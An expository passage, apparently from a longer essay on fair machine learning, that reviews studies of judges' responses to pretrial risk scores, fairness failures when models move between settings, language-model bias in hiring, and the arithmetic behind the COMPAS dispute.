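Kentucky has used some kind of pretrial risk tool since 1976. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the score. It also recommended release without money bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk. Judges usually decide bail in a few minutes, over the phone with a court officer. They could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

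In a 2018 study, the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson compared release rates before and after the reform, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report the results in a policy brief. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years had fallen below its pre-reform level. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70%, and others almost never did.

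Virginia tried something similar at sentencing. In 2002, it adopted a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail, for example to probation. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that full compliance could have raised the diversion rate by up to 25%, but the rate fell from 34% to 33%. The strictest judges diverted around 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%.

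In before-and-after comparisons like these, the effects of other changes can look like effects of the tool. The spread between judges is harder to dismiss, although some of it may reflect differences in their cases or, in Virginia, in the alternatives to jail that a district can offer. Either way, automation bias doesn't seem to have been the main problem in these two states.

### A recommendation is more than a prediction

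Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the Kentucky reform to study why judges respond to a tool. A prediction estimates a defendant's risk, while a recommendation also proposes what to do about it, which is a policy choice. The 2011 law recommended release without money bail for anyone with fewer than 14 points out of 24, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had been granting such release in 32% of cases. To match their existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points.

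Kentucky's judges could already hear each defendant's risk level before the law, and the way it was calculated stayed the same throughout Albright's study period, March 2011 to June 2013. If recommendations influenced judges only by conveying the predicted risk, the law should have had no effect. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Across about 131,000 cases, the share granted release without money bail rose by around 15 points from a base of 31%.

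The law had also made it compulsory to consider the risk level, so some judges may have been reacting to a prediction they had previously skipped. To separate the two effects, Albright looked at cases close to the cut-offs:

- Between 13 and 14 points, the label changes from moderate to high and the recommendation disappears. Defendants just below this line received release without money bail more often than those just above it, by 6.5 points before the law and 12.7 points after. The difference of 6.2 points is the most that the recommendation can account for.
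- Between 5 and 6 points, the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases.

Correcting for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation alone. Only 16% of defendants just above the line received release without money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%. The 80% is a rough estimate because the figures from before the law cover less than three months, which makes them noisy.

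Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, whereas a needless detention stays hidden. In the model, a judge sets money bail when

c(detention) / c(misconduct) < Pr(misconduct) / Pr(detention),

where c(detention) is the cost to the judge of detaining the defendant, c(misconduct) is the cost of being blamed for what a released defendant does, and Pr(detention) is the chance that a defendant with money bail stays in jail. Suppose the two costs are 1 and 5, and half of the defendants with money bail stay in jail. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, because the judge can point to the legislature, the cut-off rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk now goes home, although the judge's estimate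 of the risk is exactly the same.

The data fit this account but do not prove it, since Albright did not observe blame directly. The effect also appeared in cases where the risk level could hardly have given the judge new information. For people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's 15 points and Stevenson's four are compatible because they measure different things. Stevenson counted everyone who left jail, including people who paid bail. Some of those who benefited from the recommendation would probably have raised the money without it.

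### The same score for Black and white defendants

An earlier version of Albright (2024) also compared the law's effect on Black and white defendants. Before the reform, low- and moderate-risk defendants in both groups were released without money bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, leaving a racial gap among people with identical scores.

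If every judge had followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been released without money bail 3.3 percentage points less often than white defendants, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Comparing the two gaps comes close to measuring the framing trap directly, since an audit of the tool's recommendations would have found about a third of the actual gap.

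The Intercept (2020) reported on a 2019 study, probably an early version of the same work, which found that Kentucky judges overrode moderate scores more often for Black defendants. Stevenson told the outlet that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. The 2024 analysis mostly points to another explanation. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Stevenson's 2018 article had found the same pattern in release rates.

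In an invented example, the tool recommends release for every defendant in two counties. One county has 95 white and 5 Black defendants, and its judge follows 60% of the recommendations for each group. The other has 70 white and 30 Black defendants, and its judge follows 40% for each group. Together the judges release 85 of 165 white defendants (52%) and 15 of 35 Black defendants (43%). Neither judge treats the two groups differently, so checking each judge separately would not reveal this gap.

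Albright suggests that judges may feel less protected from criticism in racially mixed places. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether a county was rural, so the link may reflect some other difference between urban and rural courts.

The April 2025 version leaves this analysis out and uses race only as a control variable. The racial finding therefore deserves less weight than the finding about recommendations, which appears in both versions. Albright may have cut it to focus the paper on its main claim, and has not necessarily withdrawn it. The racial finding also has some support from Virginia, where, Albright notes, a later article by Stevenson and Doleac also found judges more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

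### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The study with the strongest design took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested the Public Safety Assessment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court official making the decision saw the scores and a recommendation in only a random half of first hearings. The official chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets people go home without paying.

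PBS Wisconsin described a hearing in which the tool seems to have been the deciding factor. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash, and the defence for a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, which favoured release.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 interim cases from the trial, about 40% of the total. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases decided without the tool and 24.5% of cases decided with it. The overall use of cash bail was nearly the same, at 25.2% without the tool and 25.6% with it, so the tool mostly affected who received cash bail.

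To judge whether decisions improved, the researchers had to get around the selective labels problem, and random assignment let them do so. Let B be the share of people given cash bail, M the share who would misbehave if released on a signature bond, and F the share who received a signature bond and did misbehave. Then M − F is the share who received cash bail and would otherwise have misbehaved, so the share who received cash bail needlessly is B − (M − F). M is unknown, but because a coin toss decided which cases had the tool, it is the same on average in both halves. It therefore drops out of the comparison:

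change in needless cash bail = change in B + change in F.

The court's records contain both terms on the right. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate, overall or for white and non-white people separately.

They also asked what would have happened if the judge had always followed the tool. The records give only a range of answers, because the judge often departed from its recommendations. Across that range, the tool alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, especially for non-white people. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly better than the tool's if a needless cash bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. No weighting they tried clearly favoured the tool. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts about each case. In this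 court, guaranteeing full compliance would have made decisions worse, because the judge's overrides were correcting a tool that was too strict.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for the county, which mostly agree. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the official saw the tool and 58% when the official did not. But the trial found no significant change in missed court dates, new crimes, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it.

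Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool was poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with low and high scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail, the decision that the score was meant to improve, also seemed to make little difference. The researchers estimate that it changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, even a perfect score could not have reduced missed court dates or crime by much, and nobody could have discovered this by testing the score alone.

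The trial may understate the tool's effect, because the same officials handled hearings with and without it and may have carried habits from one to the other. The absence of a significant difference also does not rule out a small one. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county would start providing the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, four years before the final results.

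### Experiments with lay people

Laboratory experiments give researchers more control over what people see. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how defendants would behave before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. Even the participants who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm, and they were poor at judging its accuracy and their own. The score also raised their predictions of risk more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

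Green and Chen separated predictions from decisions in a 2021 experiment with 2,140 lay participants. Seeing a score made people more sensitive to risk when they decided whom to detain, and this shift alone increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Better predictions therefore did not automatically lead to better decisions.

These experiments show that people can respond unequally to equal scores even without any of the pressures that courts face. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is among judges, who have experience, hear from both sides and may face voters. According to Albright, fear of blame strongly influences how judges respond, and online workers have little reason to fear blame.

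### Why the findings on race differ

Kentucky's reform seems to have widened a racial gap, while Dane County's trial found no change, but the two results may be compatible. In Kentucky, most of the difference came from courts in different places responding differently to the same law. A trial in a single county cannot detect this kind of effect, because all its defendants go before the same small group of officials. The policies also differed, since Kentucky's legislature told judges to release most defendants, while Dane County's tool was stricter than its judge.

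These studies show that the effect of human discretion on fairness depends on how strict the tool is, who overrides it and where. A fairness metric for the score doesn't measure any of these factors. The studies don't support a general rule that discretion makes a tool more or less fair.

### Drawing the boundary around the judge

To escape the framing trap, Selbst and colleagues recommend what the sociologist John Law called heterogeneous engineering, which means planning for the human and technical parts of a system together. Their example is a mobile phone, which can make a call only if there are also masts, chargers, a network company, regulators and somebody to ring. A company that designed phones without knowing about these would fail. Similarly, a designer who promises fair pretrial decisions has to plan for the judge as well as the software.

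To include the judge in the model, the court would have to record, for every case, the score, the recommendation, the decision, the reason for any override and which judge made it. The designer could then estimate u and v for each group. Kentucky's data do not even show whether the judge heard the risk level. Estimates for individual judges are harder because only 114 of the 433 judges in Albright's 2024 data had made at least 50 bail decisions both before and after the reform.

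Past overrides may also not predict how judges will treat a different tool. If judges' responses depend on blame, they will change with the wording of the recommendation, who issues it and perhaps the next election. Stevenson and Doleac note that jail populations fell sharply after New Jersey introduced risk assessment as part of a wider bail reform. Its judges owe their jobs to governors who supported the change, while Kentucky's judges face elections. This is one comparison between states that differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a model of judges' behavior might need to include how they are selected.

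Even an accurate model would not settle what to do with it. In the worked example, the designer could offset the judge's overrides by making the tool recommend detention for 21.8% of group 2 instead of 30%, since 21.8% plus 15% of the remaining 78.2% comes to 33.5%. But this would make the tool treat the two groups differently on purpose, which may be illegal, and a judge who noticed might override it more often. The court could instead require a written explanation for each override, or show judges how their overrides differ by group. These changes leave the software alone, so a designer who looks only at the model would not consider them. The aim is not to eliminate overrides. Dane County shows why a court might want to keep them, and Selbst and colleagues say that heterogeneous engineering does not mean that designers can engineer human decisions.

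A randomised trial can widen the boundary without modelling the judge. The Dane County researchers treated the whole court as a black box and compared the results with and without the tool. This is still abstraction, but the box now includes the part of the system where the judge decides. But a trial reveals little about why the result occurred, so researchers cannot tell from it what a better tool or a different instruction would have done.

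People other than the judge may also belong inside the boundary. Kentucky's 2011 tool added two points for defendants without a verified local address where they had lived for a year. A local manager of the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept that its homeless clients return to court when the organisation helps them. For these defendants, the risk the tool is meant to measure depends partly on whether someone offers that help.

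Law warned that such systems are fragile because their parts keep shifting. The small rise in Kentucky's release rate disappeared within a couple of years, so an evaluation in the first months would have given a misleadingly good result. A court that wants a guarantee about its decisions would have to keep measuring them for as long as it uses the tool.

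## The portability trap: moving a system to a new setting

Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a system, or a method for making systems fair, to a new setting without finding out how it may mislead or harm people there. For example, a court that has measured how its own judges respond to a risk score knows little about how judges in the next county will respond.

Machine learning makes it easy to move a system to a new setting because researchers sort problems by the form of the answer. Predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a new employee will perform badly and whether a defendant will reoffend are all "binary classification", or problems with a yes-or-no answer. A better algorithm therefore looks like an improvement for all three. Selbst and colleagues point out that standard software libraries reinforce this view, since the same code will train a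 model on loans or on arrests.

Fair-ML researchers adopted the habit, and many of their methods treat a definition of fairness as a reusable part. Selbst and colleagues single out a well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper", a procedure that can be applied to any classifier to make its output meet a chosen definition of fairness. A simple way for a designer to adjust a finished model is to set a separate cut-off score for each group, so that the model selects the same share of each. The designer needs only the scores and each person's group, not knowledge of what the scores mean. But the right cut-offs depend on how the scores are spread within each group, which differs from place to place.

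### Two assumptions about why groups differ

Fairness methods also rest on assumptions about the world. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, worked out what these are, and two of the three later co-wrote the 2019 paper on abstraction traps. Like Jacobs and Wallach, they distinguish the qualities that matter for a decision, such as a college applicant's perseverance, from what a college can record, such as answers to a questionnaire. A decision process is fair, by their definition, if people who are similar in the qualities that matter receive similar decisions. To judge this from the records, the designer has to assume something about the real qualities:

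- "What you see is what you get" means that the recorded features reflect the real qualities closely. Formally, the difference between any two people in the records is within a small amount ε of the real difference between them.
- "We're all equal" means that the real qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so a large gap in the records must come from how the records arose. Some people believe this as a fact. Others adopt it as a policy, for example because they think a college should not hold bad schools against the applicants who attended them.

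The first assumption supports methods that give similar decisions to people with similar records. The second supports methods that equalise results between groups, such as those that enforce statistical parity. Friedler and colleagues prove that each kind of method achieves its aim under its own assumption, and show how it can go wrong when that assumption doesn't hold.

In an invented example, two towns hire delivery drivers with a written test, which 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 pass. In the first town, the groups drive equally well, but many people in group 2 struggle with the language of the test. Hiring strictly by test result rejects good drivers there, and hiring equal shares of each group corrects the test's error. In the second town, everyone reads the language well, but group 2 contains more beginners, so hiring by test result works and hiring equal shares passes over better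 drivers for worse ones. As in the profiling and wealth cases, the data are the same in both towns, so no one can tell from the data which method is right.

Both assumptions can also be false in the same setting. If group 2 contains somewhat more beginners and the test exaggerates the difference, neither method's guarantee holds.

### A tool from a county without buses

A risk assessment can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a county has no buses. There, 30% of defendants without cars miss court, compared with 10% of those with cars. The county's tool flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, so it flags every defendant without a car. In each of the county's two main groups, 25% of defendants lack a car, so the tool treats the groups equally by every measure in the table below.

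A city with good public transport then adopts the tool. Only 10% of defendants there miss court, whether or not they have a car. But 40% of group 1 lack a car, compared with 10% of group 2.

| | County, each group | City, group 1 | City, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share without a car | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of those without a car who miss court | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 25% | 40% | 10% |
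| False positive rate | 20.6% | 40% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Nobody in the city has a risk above 20%, so a correct tool would flag no one. This tool flags group 1 at four times the rate of group 2, and nine in ten of its flags are wrong. That proportion is the same in both groups, so an audit that compared only false discovery rates would find no problem.

Two changes caused this. The groups in the city differ in car ownership, which made the flag rates unequal, and lacking a car doesn't make people miss court there, which made the flags useless. Either change could occur alone. If the city had no buses either, the flag rates would still be 40% and 10%, but the flags would be right as often as in the county.

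A change like the second one may explain why the Public Safety Assessment was poor at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, though the trial there was not designed to test this explanation.

### Fairness across states and hospitals

Researchers have measured how often a system that is fair in one setting stays fair in another. Much of the field's earlier evidence came from a single dataset, Adult Income, which was used in more than 300 fairness papers, according to *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). The task is to predict whether a person in a 1994 US survey earned more than $50,000. Only about 11% of women did, so a model can be right about most women by predicting that none of them did. When Ding and colleagues changed the income threshold, the size of the gaps between groups and the effect of the fairness methods changed considerably.

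"Retiring Adult: New Datasets for Fair Machine Learning" introduced datasets built from census surveys of all fifty states and Puerto Rico between 2014 and 2018. For each state, the researchers trained a model to predict income and then applied three common methods for achieving statistical parity between Black and white people. One method, which re-encodes the training data, reduced the gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others.

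Ding and colleagues also trained models in one state and tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap both changed unpredictably, sometimes for the better, and a model that met statistical parity in its own state could fail it in another. Results varied much less over time than between states. National models trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, but their racial gaps hardly changed. Fitting a model and cut-offs separately in each state gave an overall accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 79.2% for one national model, and both approaches kept the racial gap below one percentage point.

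American states share a currency, federal law and, in these data, a questionnaire, so moving a system between countries or institutions could well cause larger changes. But nobody makes decisions with these income predictions, so the results are evidence about metrics, and harm to people has to be studied elsewhere.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) used 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states to train a model to identify skin conditions. The model's accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other US cases, but by as much as 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

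To find the cause, Schrouff and colleagues compared the two sets of patients one variable at a time, weighting the cases to match on whatever influences that variable. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, three conditions occurred at different rates in the two sets. The photographs also differed among patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. For example, older women with one type of skin growth had a median of five pictures in Colombia and three in the US.

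Checking variables in this way matters because a fairness gap stays the same after a move under certain conditions. Let V be the features the model uses, A the group, Y the outcome and S the place. The statistical parity gap stays the same if P(V | A, S) is the same in both places, and the equalized odds gap stays the same if P(V | A, Y, S) is the same. The county's tool fails both conditions in the city because car ownership within each group differs between the two places, even among people who came to court.

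Moving a model between units of the same hospital can break a fairness guarantee. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units would stay more than three days. Its accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points between age groups. Adjusting the predictions to meet equalized odds cut this gap to 0.8 points in the general units, but the same adjustment produced a gap of 11.4 points in the hospital's cardiac units. Amsterdam had a similar problem when it piloted a welfare model that it had tried to balance between groups.

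Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 versions of a chest X-ray model on images from Boston, then tested them on images from other hospitals in the US, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by comparing how often the model missed illness in different groups of patients. Versions that performed better overall in Boston also performed better elsewhere, but versions that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative for five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. It was 0.98 for one combination and −0.50 for another. Where the correlation is negative, a hospital that picks the version that was fairest in Boston will tend to get one of the less fair versions for its own patients.

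The model versions that stayed fairest in new places were often those that encoded the least about patients' age, race and sex. Yang and colleagues measured this by freezing a trained model and testing how well its internal features could predict attributes such as a patient's race. A likely explanation is that some models use age or race as a shortcut to a diagnosis, and the shortcut fails where age or race has a different relationship to disease. Only two of the six X-ray collections record race, and both are American, so the researchers could not check racial fairness in Spain or Vietnam.

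*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity on outside data, so they wrongly flagged more healthy patients. Training on data from several centres helped. The review covers overall performance, so it cannot show which patients the extra errors affected.

### American assumptions in India

A metric can compare only the groups that someone has recorded. In India, an audit by race and sex would miss caste, a ranked identity that people are born into and that affects their access to jobs and credit. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities, and studied news reports and policy documents. They note that only one of 138 papers at the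 main fair-ML conference in 2019 and 2020 dealt substantially with a non-Western setting.

Fairness methods usually assume that the data describe the population reasonably well. When about half of Indians had no internet access, models fitted mainly the people with rich digital records, typically middle-class men. Giving more weight to the few poor women in a dataset would help only if they resembled the women who were missing from it. India also reserves places for disadvantaged castes, which implies a different test of a fair result from those common in American research.

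Sambasivan and colleagues also note that several American bans and moratoria on facial recognition followed research that exposed its errors. The research could have this effect because the United States had public datasets, freedom of information laws, companies that responded to complaints, officials who understood the technology and an active press. The interviews and documents from India suggest that people there have much less recourse when a system harms them, and that government and media often welcome AI without asking many questions. Sambasivan and colleagues argue that in these conditions, adjusting a model's output to local groups could be mere "window dressing".

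Interviews of this kind can identify assumptions that fail, but they cannot measure how much worse a given model performs as a result. The contrast with the United States may also be too sharp. For example, researchers needed unusual access to expose the bias in the American health tool that used cost as a label for need.

### One model for every setting

A fairness method can also fail when the task changes but the country stays the same. A job site, for example, ranks candidates for each employer rather than simply accepting or rejecting them. If a search returns five men and five women who are all equally qualified, each group gets half the results, but the men will get most of the attention if they fill the first five places. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the reasons why definitions from classification do not directly apply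 to search and recommendation. Results are also often personalised, users' responses affect the system, and the people who search have different interests from the people they find.

General-purpose language models take portability further. A company trains one model, and customers use it to screen job applicants, answer medical questions or write stories for children. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that no such model can be fair in general. An auditor needs a defined population to calculate a metric like the false positive rate. For a court's tool, that population is the defendants in that court, but for a general-purpose model it is unclear whom to count. Anthis and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might be used on.

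Different uses can also have conflicting requirements. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, while a doctor needs it to take pregnancy into account, so removing information about gender for the lender could make the model worse for the doctor. Developers also can't simply delete sensitive facts from the training text the way they might delete a column from a table. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal, so she had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without her country of origin, the sentence no longer makes sense.

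They acknowledge that their argument is not mathematical and that a new definition of fairness might avoid it. The argument is a good reason not to certify a language model as fair for all purposes, but a particular employer may still be able to make the model acceptably fair for one purpose.

Developers have often tested language models for bias with short artificial questions. One test gives the model a sentence about a physician and a secretary and asks which of them "she" refers to. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether these tests predict gender bias in three ordinary uses: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, short profiles of imaginary customers for product designers, and practice paragraphs for people learning English.

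For each of 40 occupations, they calculated the share of texts about men, m, and about women, f. One measure, skew, is the average of m − f, and another, neutrality, is the average of |m − f|. If a model makes every mechanic a man and every nurse a woman, its skew over these two jobs is 0, which looks perfect, but its neutrality score is 1, the worst possible. A third measure compares the texts with gender stereotypes about each job.

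Among three sizes of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, the middle size had the least bias on all three artificial tests. In ordinary uses, it had the least bias in only two of the nine combinations of use and measure, fewer than the three expected from picking a size at random. Results also differed among the ordinary uses, so a good result for bedtime stories is weak evidence of a good result for customer profiles. The study covers one kind of bias in seven models, all now old.

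The same problem occurs in hiring, where the stakes are higher. Earlier studies had found that telling a language model not to discriminate removed nearly all racial and gender bias from its decisions about job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this in a simple test where résumés differed only in names that suggested race and gender. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions against bias, interview rates now differed by up to 12%, consistently in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

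The gaps were also hard to predict. In one test, asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top 10% rule. Removing the language about diversity from a company description made little difference. Reading the models' reasoning did not help either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or gender signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

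They had more success with changes inside the models. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks used a set of artificial examples to find a direction u in these numbers that separates Black from white candidates, and the midpoint b between the two groups along it. They then replaced v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. If Black candidates average 4 along this direction and white candidates −2, the midpoint is 1, and every candidate moves to 1. The same step for gender uses a second direction. This kept the gaps below 2.5% in every setting they tried, including one in which the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. On a general knowledge test, the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

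A fix that the researchers derived from artificial examples worked on real résumés and for different companies, which is some evidence against pessimism about portability. But the fix requires access to the model's internals, and they applied it only to models with downloadable weights. It also covers only two races and two genders, so an Indian employer worried about caste would need to find and test a new direction. The résumé tests mostly lacked job descriptions, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so the size of the gaps, and even which group they favor, may have changed.

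Employers can also use a model built for hiring. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several language models with a specialised hiring model and concludes that a well-designed model can be both accurate and fair. The paper leaves a closer analysis by country and language to future work, so it does not show whether the specialised model would work any better than the others in a new setting.

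### Scripts

Selbst and colleagues explain failures of portability with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's idea of a script, which is a designer's expectations about how people will use a technology. A script works only if the people and things it relies on are there. Akrich studied generators and light bulbs that engineers had designed in France for a development project in West Africa. The engineers had allowed for different electrical sockets, but they had not considered how people in a village would share a generator, or how anyone would meter the electricity and pay for it, and the equipment failed.

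A pretrial tool might have a script in which a clerk enters a complete criminal record, the judge reads the score, and an official sends reminders to defendants with high scores. In a court that doesn't send reminders, a high score may lead only to a longer stay in jail, even though the software is the same. Selbst and colleagues worry that labeling such software "fair" encourages other courts to adopt it without asking what its script requires.

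Selbst and colleagues also write that moving a system to a new context will always disrupt the fair outcome, but the measurements do not support "always". In the X-ray study, the versions that were fairest between age groups at detecting fluid around the lungs in Boston were nearly always the fairest elsewhere too. These measurements concern predictions, while Selbst and colleagues mean wider social outcomes. Still, a more defensible claim is that nobody should assume a system will stay fair after a move without checking.

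### Can a model adapt to its new setting?

Computer scientists have long known that models can fail in new places, and they have developed methods called domain adaptation and transfer learning to deal with it. Suppose the city knows how many of its defendants lack cars but has no records of who missed court. One common method gives each of the county's cases a weight,

w(x) = P(x in the city) / P(x in the county).

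For group 1, a case without a car gets a weight of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and a case with a car gets 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. The weighted data now match car ownership in the city. But 30% of the people without cars in these data still miss court, because the method assumes that the same features carry the same risk in both places. The tool would still flag everyone without a car.

The city can do much better if it has outcomes for some of its own defendants. Among 200 defendants without cars, the county's rate predicts about 60 missed hearings, but the city would find about 20. A tool retrained on these cases would flag nobody. In this example, the technical fix for the portability trap works and needs only a modest amount of local data.

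Keeping a model fair after a move is often harder in practice. Schrouff and colleagues reviewed methods for doing this and found that most assume a simple kind of change, such as a different mix of patients. In their medical cases, several things changed at once. One method keeps only the features that meet the conditions for fairness to carry over, but in the intensive care example, no features would have met them. Other methods require outcomes from the new site and produce a separate model for each site, so they lose much of the convenience of a portable system.

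Selbst and colleagues accept that domain adaptation provides limited portability. They object that it represents a social context only as a shift in the joint distribution of features and labels, which leaves out much of what differs between places. In the two invented towns, a flag on a benefit claim led to a phone call in one and eight weeks without benefits in the other. The towns could still have identical distributions, which would leave nothing for an adaptation method to correct. A label can also mean different things in different places. Suppose the county records a missed hearing only when the judge issues a warrant, while the city also counts people who arrive late. Retraining on the city's labels would then produce a model that partly predicts lateness.

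Any of these facts can become a variable once someone records it, as researchers in domain adaptation could point out, but an algorithm given only features and labels cannot identify which facts to record. The city's court clerks could explain how they record late arrivals, and its defendants what happens after a flag.

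## The formalism trap: fairness reduced to a formula

Even with good local data, a designer has to decide what counts as a fair result. In fair machine learning this usually means choosing a formula, and designers fall into the formalism trap when they treat that formula as the full meaning of fairness.

Selbst and colleagues see two problems with reducing fairness to a formula. First, mathematics cannot show which formula to use when formulas conflict. Second, there may be no formula that captures fairness, because people care about how someone reached a decision and what it means in their society, and they keep arguing about what counts as fair.

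### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between formulas concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, kept the ones from before trial, and looked up whether each person had a new arrest within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag. These are their results for the Black and white defendants whom they could follow for the full two years:

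| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica pointed to the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Other researchers defended the tool's calibration, since the same score meant about the same risk regardless of a defendant's race.

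The data contained a mistake, but the dispute was not about the facts. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the share of flagged people who reoffended, but it barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction.

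### Why the tool could not satisfy both sides

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a tool whose flags were equally reliable across groups had to have unequal error rates in Broward County. The argument uses only arithmetic. In a group of N people, p is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders the tool misses), and PPV is the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are right, or one minus the false discovery rate).

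1. In this group, pN people reoffend, and the tool flags pN(1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.8, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

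If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Wrong flags (one for every four right ones) | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

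The tool is four times as likely to flag an innocent person in group 1 as one in the other group, although it catches reoffenders equally well in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

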